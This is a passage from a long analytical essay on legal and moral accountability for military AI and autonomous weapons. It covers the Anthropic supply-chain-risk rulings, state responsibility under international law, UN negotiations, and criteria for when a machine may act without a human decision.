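In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, held the designation unlawful under one statute, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another, by two judges to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that this second statute depends on what a company does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement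 of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The appeals court's ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but does not bar other agencies from using Claude.

Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that he thought the court would probably grant it.

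The principle that responsibility should match control gives each side part of what it wants. Before signing a contract, a supplier has full control over whether to sell, and it would share the blame if it knowingly sold a model for a task the model could not do safely. Refusing at that stage is a responsible use of control, and the department can still buy elsewhere. But if a supplier can change or block a model during an operation, the commander answers for results that the supplier can alter. A company that insists on keeping that power should also answer for the deaths that a refusal causes. It would be better to write the limits into the contract and test how the model applies them. The supplier would then leave that version alone until both sides agreed to change it, so the commander would at least know beforehand what the model was likely to refuse.

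## States

The people at risk from a weapon are not parties to the contract between the defence department and its supplier. If the weapon kills one of them unlawfully, international law treats the commander, the procurement office and the ministry as a single party, the state. Nobody has to find out which official mishandled a warning before holding the state responsible.

The main rules on state responsibility are in a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* applies them to military AI. A state is responsible if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

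### Whose act it was

| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | Harbour example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The state's own organs, such as its armed forces | The navy's crew runs the gun |
| 5 | Bodies that a law empowers to use public authority | A private firm with a legal power to stop ships runs the gun |
| 8 | People acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | A militia attacks with armed drone boats on the navy's orders |

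Under Article 7, the conduct of a state organ is still an act of the state when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The navy could not disown the harbour shot by arguing that the commander broke standing orders.

Article 8 is the hardest to satisfy. In a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the operation. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) points out that financing, organising and equipping a group, selecting its targets and planning its operations did not amount to effective control. A state can therefore give a militia armed drone boats without the militia's attacks becoming the state's own acts.

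Attributing a machine's actions to a state is fairly easy when the armed forces run the machine. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) argues that under Article 4 it makes no difference who or what carried out the final step. Boutin is more cautious, because the articles deal only with human conduct. In her view, something a person did or failed to do must have contributed to the breach. If an air-defence system fires by itself and its operator has no real chance to stop it, the operator's conduct may be too weakly connected to the breach. But somebody in the armed forces or the government chose to deploy the system and set its limits, and that conduct is also attributable to the state, so neither account leaves a gap in attribution.

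Boutin also considers whether a far more independent AI could one day count as the state's agent under Article 8. This would settle attribution but lend support to the idea that machines are moral agents, which she thinks is highly debatable. Treating the AI as an agent also seems unnecessary as long as people decide whether to switch it on.

### Proving a breach

Suppose the two fishermen came from a neighbouring country and its government brought a claim. It would have to show that the navy broke a rule, which the deaths alone do not prove. Its best argument would be about precautions, given the extended firing area and the missing rain warning. State responsibility does not generally require proof of intent or fault, so the claim could succeed even if every prosecution failed. If the breach was the order to use automatic mode there, the government would not need to explain what went wrong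 inside the classifier.

In the freak-wave version of the case, everyone took proper care, so there is probably no breach. The neighbouring state would then have no claim, even though two of its citizens died.

If the fishermen were from the navy's own country, no foreign government would have an obvious reason to complain. Their families would depend on national courts, which are often reluctant to judge combat decisions, or on human rights law. The UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (December 2025) affirms that human rights law applies to these weapons alongside humanitarian law.

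### Duties before deployment

A state can break the law before anyone is hurt, since responsibility requires a breach but not damage. Boutin relies partly on the Geneva Conventions, whose parties must respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. She reads this as a duty to design and train military AI in line with that law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the conventions, is more specific. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

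Boutin concludes that a state buying a system must seek information from the supplier and test the product, and that neither secrecy nor wilful blindness excuses a failure to do so. If a system cannot be made to comply with a rule, the state must halt the project or give people a large enough role to ensure compliance. She argues that Article 36 also covers some software that only recommends targets. That seems right, because a hurried crew may readily confirm a recommendation.

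The closed-zone condition in the harbour gun's legal review was a reasonable way to deal with "some circumstances". But a careful reviewer who had read the test report would also have either asked for tests in heavy rain or limited automatic mode to fair weather. A later software update could make even a careful review out of date.

Reviews do less to make states accountable to outsiders, because Article 36 does not require states to publish them. According to Nayak and colleagues, no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. They propose that a panel review such weapons, with members including an independent expert on AI governance and a specialist in humanitarian law. States would deposit the findings with the ICRC within 90 days of a weapon being ready for use. Not every state has accepted the duty to conduct reviews. Türkiye, which has not joined the protocol, told the UN expert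 group in September 2026 that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations, a UN transcript shows.

### What a responsible state must do

A state that has committed a wrongful act must stop the act if it is continuing, offer appropriate guarantees against repetition, and make reparation. In the harbour, the navy would have to stop using automatic mode outside the closed zone. Its guarantees might include installing the bad-weather update and requiring commanders to read test warnings. Reparation might combine compensation with a formal apology. Guarantees are especially useful with machines because every copy of the gun may share the same fault, and punishing one commander would not make the other harbours safer.

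Boutin notes that these duties arise whether or not anyone brings a claim. Making a state perform them is much harder. Nayak and colleagues examined eleven cyber operations attributed to states and found comparatively strong technical evidence of who was behind them, but almost no compensation or legal consequences. They note that no state has been held accountable for NotPetya, malicious software that did an estimated $10 billion of damage across 65 countries in 2017.

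### Liability without a war crime

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts" for serious violations of humanitarian law by autonomous weapons. (A tort is a civil wrong, usually remedied by compensation.) If such a weapon sank a cruise ship and nobody had acted intentionally or recklessly, a criminal court would have nobody to convict, but the state would still be responsible. Diego Mauri calls state liability "killer pays", echoing the environmental principle that the polluter pays.

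A claim for a serious violation still requires proof that someone broke humanitarian law. Strict liability could remove that requirement too, so that even the families in the freak-wave case would receive compensation. Boutin points to the International Law Commission's work on hazardous activities, which are lawful but can lead to liability for environmental damage. She thinks states should debate a similar regime for military AI. Such a regime would need new rules.

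States sometimes pay without admitting a breach. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Iran sued, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability. A standing rule requiring such payments could have gotten the families compensation years earlier, and would also help victims whose governments are unwilling to sue.

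The most serious objection to strict liability is that it would treat similar victims differently, since the family of a civilian lawfully killed by an artillery shell usually has no right to compensation. Making states pay only for deaths caused by autonomous weapons might also encourage them to use artillery where the autonomous weapon would kill fewer people. Supporters can answer that people who use autonomous weapons understand less about the risk they impose. This answer works for a gun that has never been tested in rain, but not for a weapon with a long safety record that is better than artillery's. Compensating civilians whatever weapon harmed them would be more consistent, but it would cost far more and so be harder for states to accept.

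A rich state, like a rich company, might pay compensation and carry on as before, with taxpayers bearing the cost. But the state and the individual can both be held responsible, so a payment need not end an investigation of the commander.

Nayak and colleagues have drafted a treaty clause for autonomous cyber weapons. It would make a state responsible for harm that a system causes within its deployment authorisation, whether or not a person helped choose the target. To escape responsibility, the state would have to show that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits and that the system scored above a threshold for human control when deployed.

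The score is a weighted average of how well the state can understand the system (25%), predict it (25%), override it (30%), intervene in time (10%) and audit it afterwards (10%). The threshold rises with the chance that a target is civilian, and is 0.875 when that chance is 85%. A system that gets 0.6 for override and 1 for everything else would score 0.88 and pass. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge this and would therefore also check each component separately. They describe the weights as illustrative, so a court could hardly treat the threshold as a legal standard.

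A larger problem with the clause is that the main rule no longer covers a system once it exceeds its authorisation. Under Article 7, a state remains responsible for a sailor who exceeds orders. A treaty should be at least as strict about such systems as existing law is about sailors.

### States that supply others

A state that supplies a weapon, software or data is not usually responsible for everything the recipient does with it, but it can be responsible for its own contribution. Article 16 covers states that knowingly aid or assist another state's wrongful act. In Boutin's example, one state uses AI to suggest targets to an ally, which is supposed to verify them but attacks without adequate human approval. The supplier can become responsible once it learns of this, perhaps because the ally keeps hitting the wrong targets. The duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law may also cover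 a supplier that should have known.

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 forbids its parties to authorise transfers of arms that they know will be used in war crimes, and requires them to assess the risk of other exports. It covers parts and components as well as whole weapons, and Boutin argues that these include AI technology for weapons. A collection of training pictures less clearly counts as a component.

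Suppose an ally had supplied the recordings for the harbour gun, knowing that they contained almost no fishing boats in rain, and had not mentioned it. The ally would deserve some blame, but Article 16 would probably not apply, because the ally did not know of any unlawful attack. But a supplier that keeps updating the gun and receives its error reports can learn what is going wrong and change it, so it has little excuse for continuing its support unchanged.

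States must also take reasonable steps to stop private companies within their jurisdiction from contributing to human rights abuses. Boutin rejects the excuse that technology companies are too international to regulate, although she thinks states would regulate them better by working together.

### Three kinds of attribution

It can be much harder to identify the state behind a piece of malicious software than the state that owns a gun in a harbour. In October 2026, Malik and colleagues proposed separating three findings, since evidence for one may not establish the others.

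| Level | What investigators must establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Which state's system acted | NotPetya: reused code and shared infrastructure pointed to Russian military intelligence |
| Operational | Which unit or commander configured and activated it | Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme: no public record names the unit |
| Command | Whether the authorising commander knew, or should have known, what kind of acts it would carry out, and failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful use | Volt Typhoon, an intrusion into American infrastructure: no public record shows the Chinese chain of command |

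Separating these findings stops investigators from treating proof against a state as proof against a commander. But the operational level requires more than Article 4 does, because a state is responsible for its armed forces even if nobody can identify the unit. The command level uses the ICC's test for command responsibility, which requires a crime by subordinates, so the earlier difficulty with machines applies here too.

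Malik and colleagues add a fourth level, accountability to a state's own legislature. Within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for offensive cyber operations that could affect civilian infrastructure, a government would have to notify a committee with access to secrets. They studied six national oversight bodies and found that at most one, the pair of intelligence committees in the US Congress, could lawfully receive such a notice today. Britain and Australia give their committees access to secret material but largely keep them away from current operations. Malik and colleagues prefer a rule closer to Canada's, under which a minister can delay a review during an operation but must give reasons and let it proceed afterwards. The proposal would not directly help foreign victims, but it would ensure that someone outside the government knew a record existed.

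### What the United Nations text lost

The accountability section of the UN expert group's December 2025 draft affirmed that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions, because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and called for this to be considered throughout a weapon's lifecycle. States would have to ensure individual accountability, suppress violations and investigate incidents that might have broken the law. The draft also recommended interfaces that people can understand and training in a system's limitations. In *Box V* (March 2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots welcomed the statement about machines.

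The UN's disarmament office lists the group's report, adopted in September, as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). The comparison below relies on delegates' statements and the account by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, not on the adopted wording.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Cannot pass to machines | Accountability measures remain, but the accounts do not settle whether this sentence does |
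| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages | No references remain |
| Scope | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference remains |
| Modified weapons | A new legal review after significant changes | France lists this among the missing elements |

Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. It also reports that the text lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Of the four, traceability matters most for accountability. None of these words were in the December draft, so states must have added them during 2026 and then removed them.

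Removing design and development has less legal effect than it appears to, because Article 36 still covers weapons development for the states it binds. The adopted report also keeps measures for various stages of the lifecycle, but states now have one fewer text to cite when they press others to correct a weapon early.

Suppliers also received less attention. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. On 3 September the chair deleted what appears to be a later version of that paragraph. In the transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), he explains that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted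 the text to address transfers and the risk of weapons reaching the wrong hands. The chair's drafting concern was sound, but he could have kept the subject by restating existing duties for the states bound by them.

Even the surviving provisions may change little. Türkiye put on record its understanding that they create no new obligations and that "must" refers only to a state's existing obligations.

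### The November 2026 decision

The report went to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as its president explained in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. An expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reports.

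Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty remains possible, though she acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that in October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations on an instrument. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, had asked for one year of negotiations.

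Russia and the United States opposed binding rules. In September, according to a United Nations transcript, Russia had argued that existing law already applies in full, that autonomous weapons may reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Russia is right that no treaty is needed to make a state responsible for its armed forces, because existing law already does so. The law is much less clear about what a state must test, when it must review a modified weapon, and whether anyone compensates the victims of a lawful mistake. The United States itself told the September meeting that the experts needed more time to consider when and how states should review modifications.

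The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty. Campaigners could seek a treaty elsewhere, as others did in the 1990s, when a group of states agreed a ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention. South Africa wanted negotiations but warned against moving the talks, because competing processes could deepen divisions and leave out major military powers. The mine ban supports both sides of this argument. Most of the world's states joined it, but Russia, China and the United States never did, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states later decided to leave as they prepared for a possible war with Russia. States that want stricter reviews, or compensation for victims, can adopt them in national law without waiting for the experts to finish.

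## When immediate action may be left to a machine

States that write their own rules must first decide what to permit. A sound rule would permit *reasoned and bounded delegation*, meaning delegation that has set limits and that an identifiable person can justify in advance. A ban on every machine that acts without a human decision at the time would be too broad, because it would cover automatic brakes and the guns that defend ships against missiles. Permitting any use that an officer is willing to sign for would be too lax, because it would have permitted the harbour shot.

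### Three questions and six limits

Before switching a machine on, a named person with the authority to refuse must be able to answer three questions:

1. Why would a human decision be too slow, or worse, in this situation?
2. What evidence shows that the machine is reliable in these conditions?
3. Who will answer for the result?

The answers also have to be good. "The enemy is doing it" is a poor answer to the first question, and a commander with no better one should leave the machine off. The answers have to be written down beforehand, because people can nearly always find a reason afterwards and because a written reason gives others the chance to object.

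The same person must set six limits, which closely follow measures in the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025. The right-hand column shows settings that might have been reasonable in the harbour.

| Limit | What the person must settle | Harbour gun |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | What the machine may act against | Small boats heading for a ship at speed |
| Area | Where it may act | The closed zone and nothing beyond it |
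| Duration | When the permission runs out | Two hours, or when heavy rain begins |
| Number of actions | How often it may act before a person takes over | One boat, then back to manual mode |
| Changes to the task | Whether it may alter its own limits or target description | Never, and a software update cancels the permission until someone has tested it |
| Shutdown | How people stop it, and what it does if they cannot | A stop button, and manual mode if the crew's controls fail |

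The limit on the number of actions matters more for machines than for people because a machine is more likely to repeat an error. A classifier that labels one fishing boat in the rain as hostile will probably mislabel the rest of the fleet too, while a tired sailor who misjudges one boat may judge the next one correctly.

Software agents need similar limits. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that negligence law requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happens. A company therefore cannot excuse itself by saying its agent was unpredictable, because the unpredictability was part of the foreseeable risk. They conclude that a responsible director or official could not authorise such an agent without measures that limit its authority and allow someone to revoke it.

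Limits on area and time can make up for some ignorance about how a machine behaves, and they should be tighter the less anyone knows. But limits only contain the harm from an error, and a contained error can still kill the people in one boat. So if nobody has tested a gun in rain, it should not fire near civilian boats in rain even once.

### How much time a person has

The first question often comes down to arithmetic. In this illustrative example, a ship's sensors pick up a missile at 6 km, the ship must engage it by the time it is 2 km away, and identifying it takes 8 seconds. The time left for a human decision is

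(6,000 m − 2,000 m) / speed − 8 s

| Speed of the missile | Time to travel from 6 km to 2 km | Time left for a human decision |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 13.3 s | 5.3 s |
| 500 m/s | 8.0 s | 0 s |
| 900 m/s | 4.4 s | None (3.6 s too little even for identification) |

Five seconds may be enough for a trained sailor to veto a shot if something on the screen looks wrong, but not to investigate. A missile travelling at 500 m/s or more gets through if a person must first decide to fire.

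In the last row, the machine also takes the full 8 seconds to identify the missile. Leaving the decision to the machine does not help in this case, because it would have to fire before it had identified the target. The ship needs quicker identification or earlier warning. It would have to detect the 900 m/s missile at 9.2 km to finish identifying it in time, and at 13.7 km to give a sailor five seconds as well. A missile that skims the waves stays below the horizon until it is close, so a more powerful radar on the same mast may not detect it that far away, but an aircraft overhead might.

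The harbour gun is a different case. Suppose attack boats travel at 20 m/s, the gun must fire before they come within 500 m, and identification again takes 8 seconds. If the cameras can detect a boat at 3 km in clear weather, the crew has nearly two minutes to decide. If heavy rain cuts this range to 850 m, they have between nine and ten seconds. The nine-second delay therefore suited the worst weather, and engineers who fixed it for all weathers took away time that the crew would usually have had. On the night of the shooting, the commander could truthfully have said that a human decision would be rushed. But the rain also made the classifier less trustworthy, so the second question counted against leaving the decision to the machine.

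### The duty to use whatever errs less

The moral case for delegation rests on mistakes as well as speed:

1. If two methods would achieve the same legitimate aim, people ought to use the one likely to wrong fewer people, unless something equally important counts against it.
2. In some conditions, a machine would wrong fewer people than the humans available.
3. Nothing equally important counts against using the machine in those conditions.
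4. So people ought to use the machine in those conditions.

The first premise is hard to reject, and the legal rule of precautions supports it. The best-known defender of the second premise is the roboticist Ronald Arkin. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) recounts his argument that machines might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because engineers can program a machine to hold fire when in doubt and it has no fear, anger or frustration that might lead it to commit a crime. Arkin also thought that "daunting problems" remained, particularly in distinguishing targets from everything else.

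Whether a machine errs less depends on what it replaces. El País (Uruguay)'s *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos*, a Spanish version of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that some experts think AI should eventually be compulsory in weapons. They argue that an artillery shell has no information about what it will hit, whereas a weapon with a camera can at least check. That comparison is fair if the alternative is a shell, but a machine that replaces a pilot watching a video link has to do much better to count as an improvement.

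Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that a machine could be better on average without being better in every situation. Researchers have found image classifiers that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that any person would catch. People also make mistakes that a machine would avoid, so these errors do not refute the second premise, but they do show that the argument leaves out a third option, which is to use both people and machines.

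Suppose 1,000 civilian boats approach the harbour. Sailors by themselves would wrongly fire on 20, and the gun by itself on 10. If a sailor with a minute to look at the camera picture would notice 7 of the gun's 10 mistakes, the two together would wrongly fire on only 3. A sailor with two seconds might notice none of them, and then the gun by itself would be the best protection available. So where there is time for a useful check, the duty to use whatever errs less usually supports keeping a person involved. (The Patriot incidents are a reminder that supervisors may notice far fewer mistakes than planners expect.)

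### Respect for the person killed

Critics who reject the third premise hold that some decisions should not belong to machines however few errors they make. One version of this argument concerns human dignity:

1. Even in war, anyone who takes a life must treat the victim as a person.
2. A machine that selects a human target cannot do this, and nobody else decides whether that particular person lives or dies.
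3. So it is wrong to let machines select people to kill.

Amoroso and Tamburrini take the argument mainly from Sparrow's later work, which builds on Thomas Nagel's ideas. The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a robot that attacks according to its program shows no disrespect, just as a lion shows none when it hunts its prey. The comparison leaves out the people who send the robot, who have no counterpart in the lion's hunt.

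Artillery is a harder case for the critics. A gun crew that shells a trench does not decide which soldiers in it will die, and few people think this makes shelling a special affront to dignity. Critics can say that the crew at least chose to attack the people in that trench, while the user of an autonomous weapon may not know whether it will find anyone. That difference is real, but it shrinks as the weapon is limited to a smaller area and a shorter time. A civilian might also care more about surviving than about whether a human made the decision.

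The argument is strongest against weapons that search a wide area for anything shaped like a person, and it barely applies to a gun that shoots at missiles. The risk of proliferation is also a practical reason to treat human targets separately. Before the November conference, the UN human rights office warned that weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

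### Missing moral judgement

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in the Afghan mountains. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, and he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, nevertheless argues against letting machines make such decisions:

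1. In close combat, deciding whether to shoot requires people to infer intentions from context and behaviour. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.
2. AI compares sensor readings with statistical patterns, which is computing and not judging.
3. So AI cannot replace human judgement in close combat.

His own story complicates this conclusion, since a person exercised judgement with good information and still got it wrong. Ramos accepts that a system that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, which supports using machines to advise. His second premise is also stronger than he needs. A system that reliably holds fire protects the child, whether or not its internal process deserves to be called judgement. AI systems now do many things that people once thought required judgement, so the claim that they are structurally incapable of this one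 may prove wrong. The safer claim is that nobody should rely on a machine in a crowded street until someone has shown that it works there. Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is much less to confuse them.

Better recognition would answer only part of the objection, because soldiers sometimes spare people whom they may lawfully kill. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, did not shoot an enemy who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. A machine that applied the law perfectly would have fired. Amoroso and Tamburrini similarly distinguish checking that a target is legitimate from valuing a human life. Some soldiers also use their discretion to kill people they ought to spare. On balance, the possibility of mercy is still a reason to keep people in charge of killing people, but it is no reason to stop a machine from shooting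 down a missile.

### A shortage of time that people created

Another objection is directed at the first question:

1. Lack of time can justify leaving a decision to a machine.
2. Armed forces often lack time because they and their opponents keep building faster weapons.
3. People cannot justify what they do by a necessity that they created themselves.
4. So lack of time often fails to justify delegation.

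Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that faster offensive weapons will leave supervisors with only the illusion of control. They also fear that autonomous weapons on opposing sides could react to each other and start a war that nobody chose. Requiring human decisions would keep attacks slow enough for people to follow.

The third premise applies to whoever created the shortage of time. A ship's captain did not design the missile, and it would be absurd to tell the crew to accept their deaths because the world's navies have been in an arms race. The objection is much stronger against attackers, who can usually wait, and against officials who could have bought earlier warning but preferred an automatic gun. An answer to the first question therefore has to explain why nobody could reasonably have provided more time.

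If the enemy jams a drone's radio link, a human can't make the decision at all. An attacking force, unlike a ship under attack, can avoid this problem by not sending the drone. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that jamming could let operators escape liability. Once a drone loses contact, people can be judged only on what they decided before launch, when they had seen examples of the target category but not the actual target. That is true, but on the ICRC's view that an attack begins at activation, they are responsible for the decision to launch.

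### What a checklist can miss

Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, would probably find these questions and limits too narrow. She argues that work on responsible AI, responsibility by design and lifecycle rules largely concerns legal compliance, although a lawful act may still be wrong, and that a vague label such as "responsible AI" can weaken ethical thinking. She sees responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force must answer to those it affects and regard them as humans, not data points. She would ask whether current choices are likely to lead to a more violent future, rather than how to make a weapon comply with the law.

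This is a good criticism of any test that examines one use at a time. A thousand commanders could each have good reasons for switching on a gun and together still make war faster and easier to start. A commander in a harbour cannot be expected to work out that combined effect, so ministries should consider it when they decide whether to buy the guns, and they should have to give reasons for that decision too. But the commander must still decide what to do tonight, with the gun already installed and attack boats on the way, and the criticism does not help with that decision. Having to write down who might die at least makes the commander think about them.

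### Four sets of limits

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject any single rule for all weapons. They distinguish five levels of human control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A human selects and engages the target.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a human supervises and can veto.
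5. A program selects and attacks without further human involvement.

The first two levels are the default. States could agree on exceptions at levels 3 and 4 through "bridge rules", which would set the control required according to what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Level 4 would be acceptable only for weapons that defend against objects such as missiles. Level 3 could cover targets that people chose while planning the attack, and human targets in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or swarm would be a reason to require more control.

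Level 5 is ruled out unless the area and time are so small that a person has in effect chosen the target. A salvo of missiles fired at a particular line of tanks is acceptable because a person chose those tanks, but a missile that searches a "kill box" for any suitable target is not. Britain's Brimstone missile originally worked only in the second way. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow this, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

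The timing example shows a weakness in the fourth level. When a missile is approaching at 900 m/s, a supervisor has no time to veto anything, so a weapon officially at level 4 is in practice at level 5. Under the model, such a weapon is permissible only through the exception for very small areas and very short times, and it would be more honest to say so.

The ICRC starts from the opposite default. It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and permit the rest under restrictions, including human supervision. In August 2026, it again asked states to ban those that target people and to limit other autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature (ICRC, 2026). Anews reports that it repeated its call for prohibitions after the November conference. The choice of default matters when someone invents a weapon that no rule mentions. Amoroso and Tamburrini would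 forbid it to choose its own targets until states agreed otherwise, while the ICRC would allow this within its general restrictions. The stricter default is safer, but under a consensus rule, one hostile state could block a sensible exception.

The United Nations draft covers all six limits in the test. It calls for restrictions on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements, and for timely deactivation or a mechanism by which the weapon disables itself. Under the draft, a system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and its use should be restricted to military objects within a defined perimeter. All of these measures are worded with "should". The draft provides for bounded delegation but not reasoned delegation, because it never calls for a justification for leaving the decision to a machine.

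US Directive 3000.09, the American defence department's policy on autonomous weapons, comes closer to requiring a reason. It requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", although many people believe it requires a human decision for every shot. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The 2012 version exempted supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they do not select people as targets. (A saturation attack sends more missiles than the defenders can deal with one at a time.) The January 2023 version kept this exemption and added one for defending uncrewed vehicles. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

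| | Amoroso and Tamburrini | ICRC | UN draft of December 2025 | US directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People as targets | A human must choose or approve each one | Banned | Use "should" be restricted to military objects | Allowed with senior approval |
| Defence against fast missiles | Supervision with a veto, if states agree | Allowed under supervision | Allowed within the limits | Allowed under supervision, without senior review |
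| Weapons that no special rule covers | A human chooses the target | Allowed within general restrictions | Existing law and the general measures | Senior officials decide |
| Present status | Scholars' proposal | Request to states | Experts agreed a later version in September 2026 and left its legal nature open | National policy, which the department can change |

All four leave room for missile defence, so the disagreement seems to be mainly about attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that a weapon that fails an American review today could pass tomorrow if officials change the policy. An international rule would be harder to change, but none exists yet, and states have given themselves two more years to develop one.

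### Ships and cars

Phalanx is an American gun that finds, tracks and fires on missiles approaching a ship. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby, which strengthened the case for automatic mode. A 1991 accident showed the need for caution. A Phalanx on another frigate fired at decoys that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse a missile, and hit the *Missouri*. Evidence that the gun can hit missiles over open water therefore doesn't show that it is safe to use near friendly ships.

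Automatic emergency braking has much the same justification. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 21 metres before touching the brake. In 2022 Jessica Cicchino, of the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that braking systems that detect pedestrians were associated with about 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, but not on unlit roads at night. Needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, but it usually does far less harm than a wrongful shot.

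| Condition | Ship's gun at sea | Automatic emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| A human would be too slow or worse | Meets for fast missiles | Meets |
| Reliable in these conditions | Meets if tests cover them; unknown near friendly decoys | Meets in daylight; doubtful on unlit roads |
| Someone answers | Meets: the captain | Meets: the manufacturer for the system, the driver for the rest of the driving |
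| Targets | Meets: fast objects heading for the ship | Meets: obstacles in the car's path |
| Area | Meets: a few kilometres around the ship | Meets: the road just ahead |
| Duration | Meets if the captain ends automatic mode when the threat has passed | Meets for each action, though the system is always on |
| Number of actions | Meets: the ammunition soon runs out | Fails, but at little cost |
| Changes to the task | Meets if the firing criteria are fixed | Meets if the manufacturer tests each update |
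| Shutdown | Meets, though perhaps too late for the first burst | Meets: the driver can override it |

The brakes fail one condition without being objectionable, which seems right, because limiting them to three emergency stops a day would only make cars more dangerous. How strictly each limit should apply depends on how bad and how reversible a mistake would be.

### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said at a press event that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers about two years earlier. According to his account, first published in *New Scientist* and reported in Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian unit sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to "Terminator" mode, in which AI searched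 a set area and attacked what it found. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Tyson (2026), in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

The evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest. Nobody recorded the attack. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found what Kokhanovskyy described as a couple of soldiers and a truck, and people inferred that the autonomous drones had hit them. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* reports that he supplied the technology but did not oversee the test. According to *Potrjeno* (2026), a Slovenian report, the bodies looked much like those of soldiers killed by ordinary drones. That is consistent with his account, but one would also expect it if ordinary drones had killed them during the counterattack.

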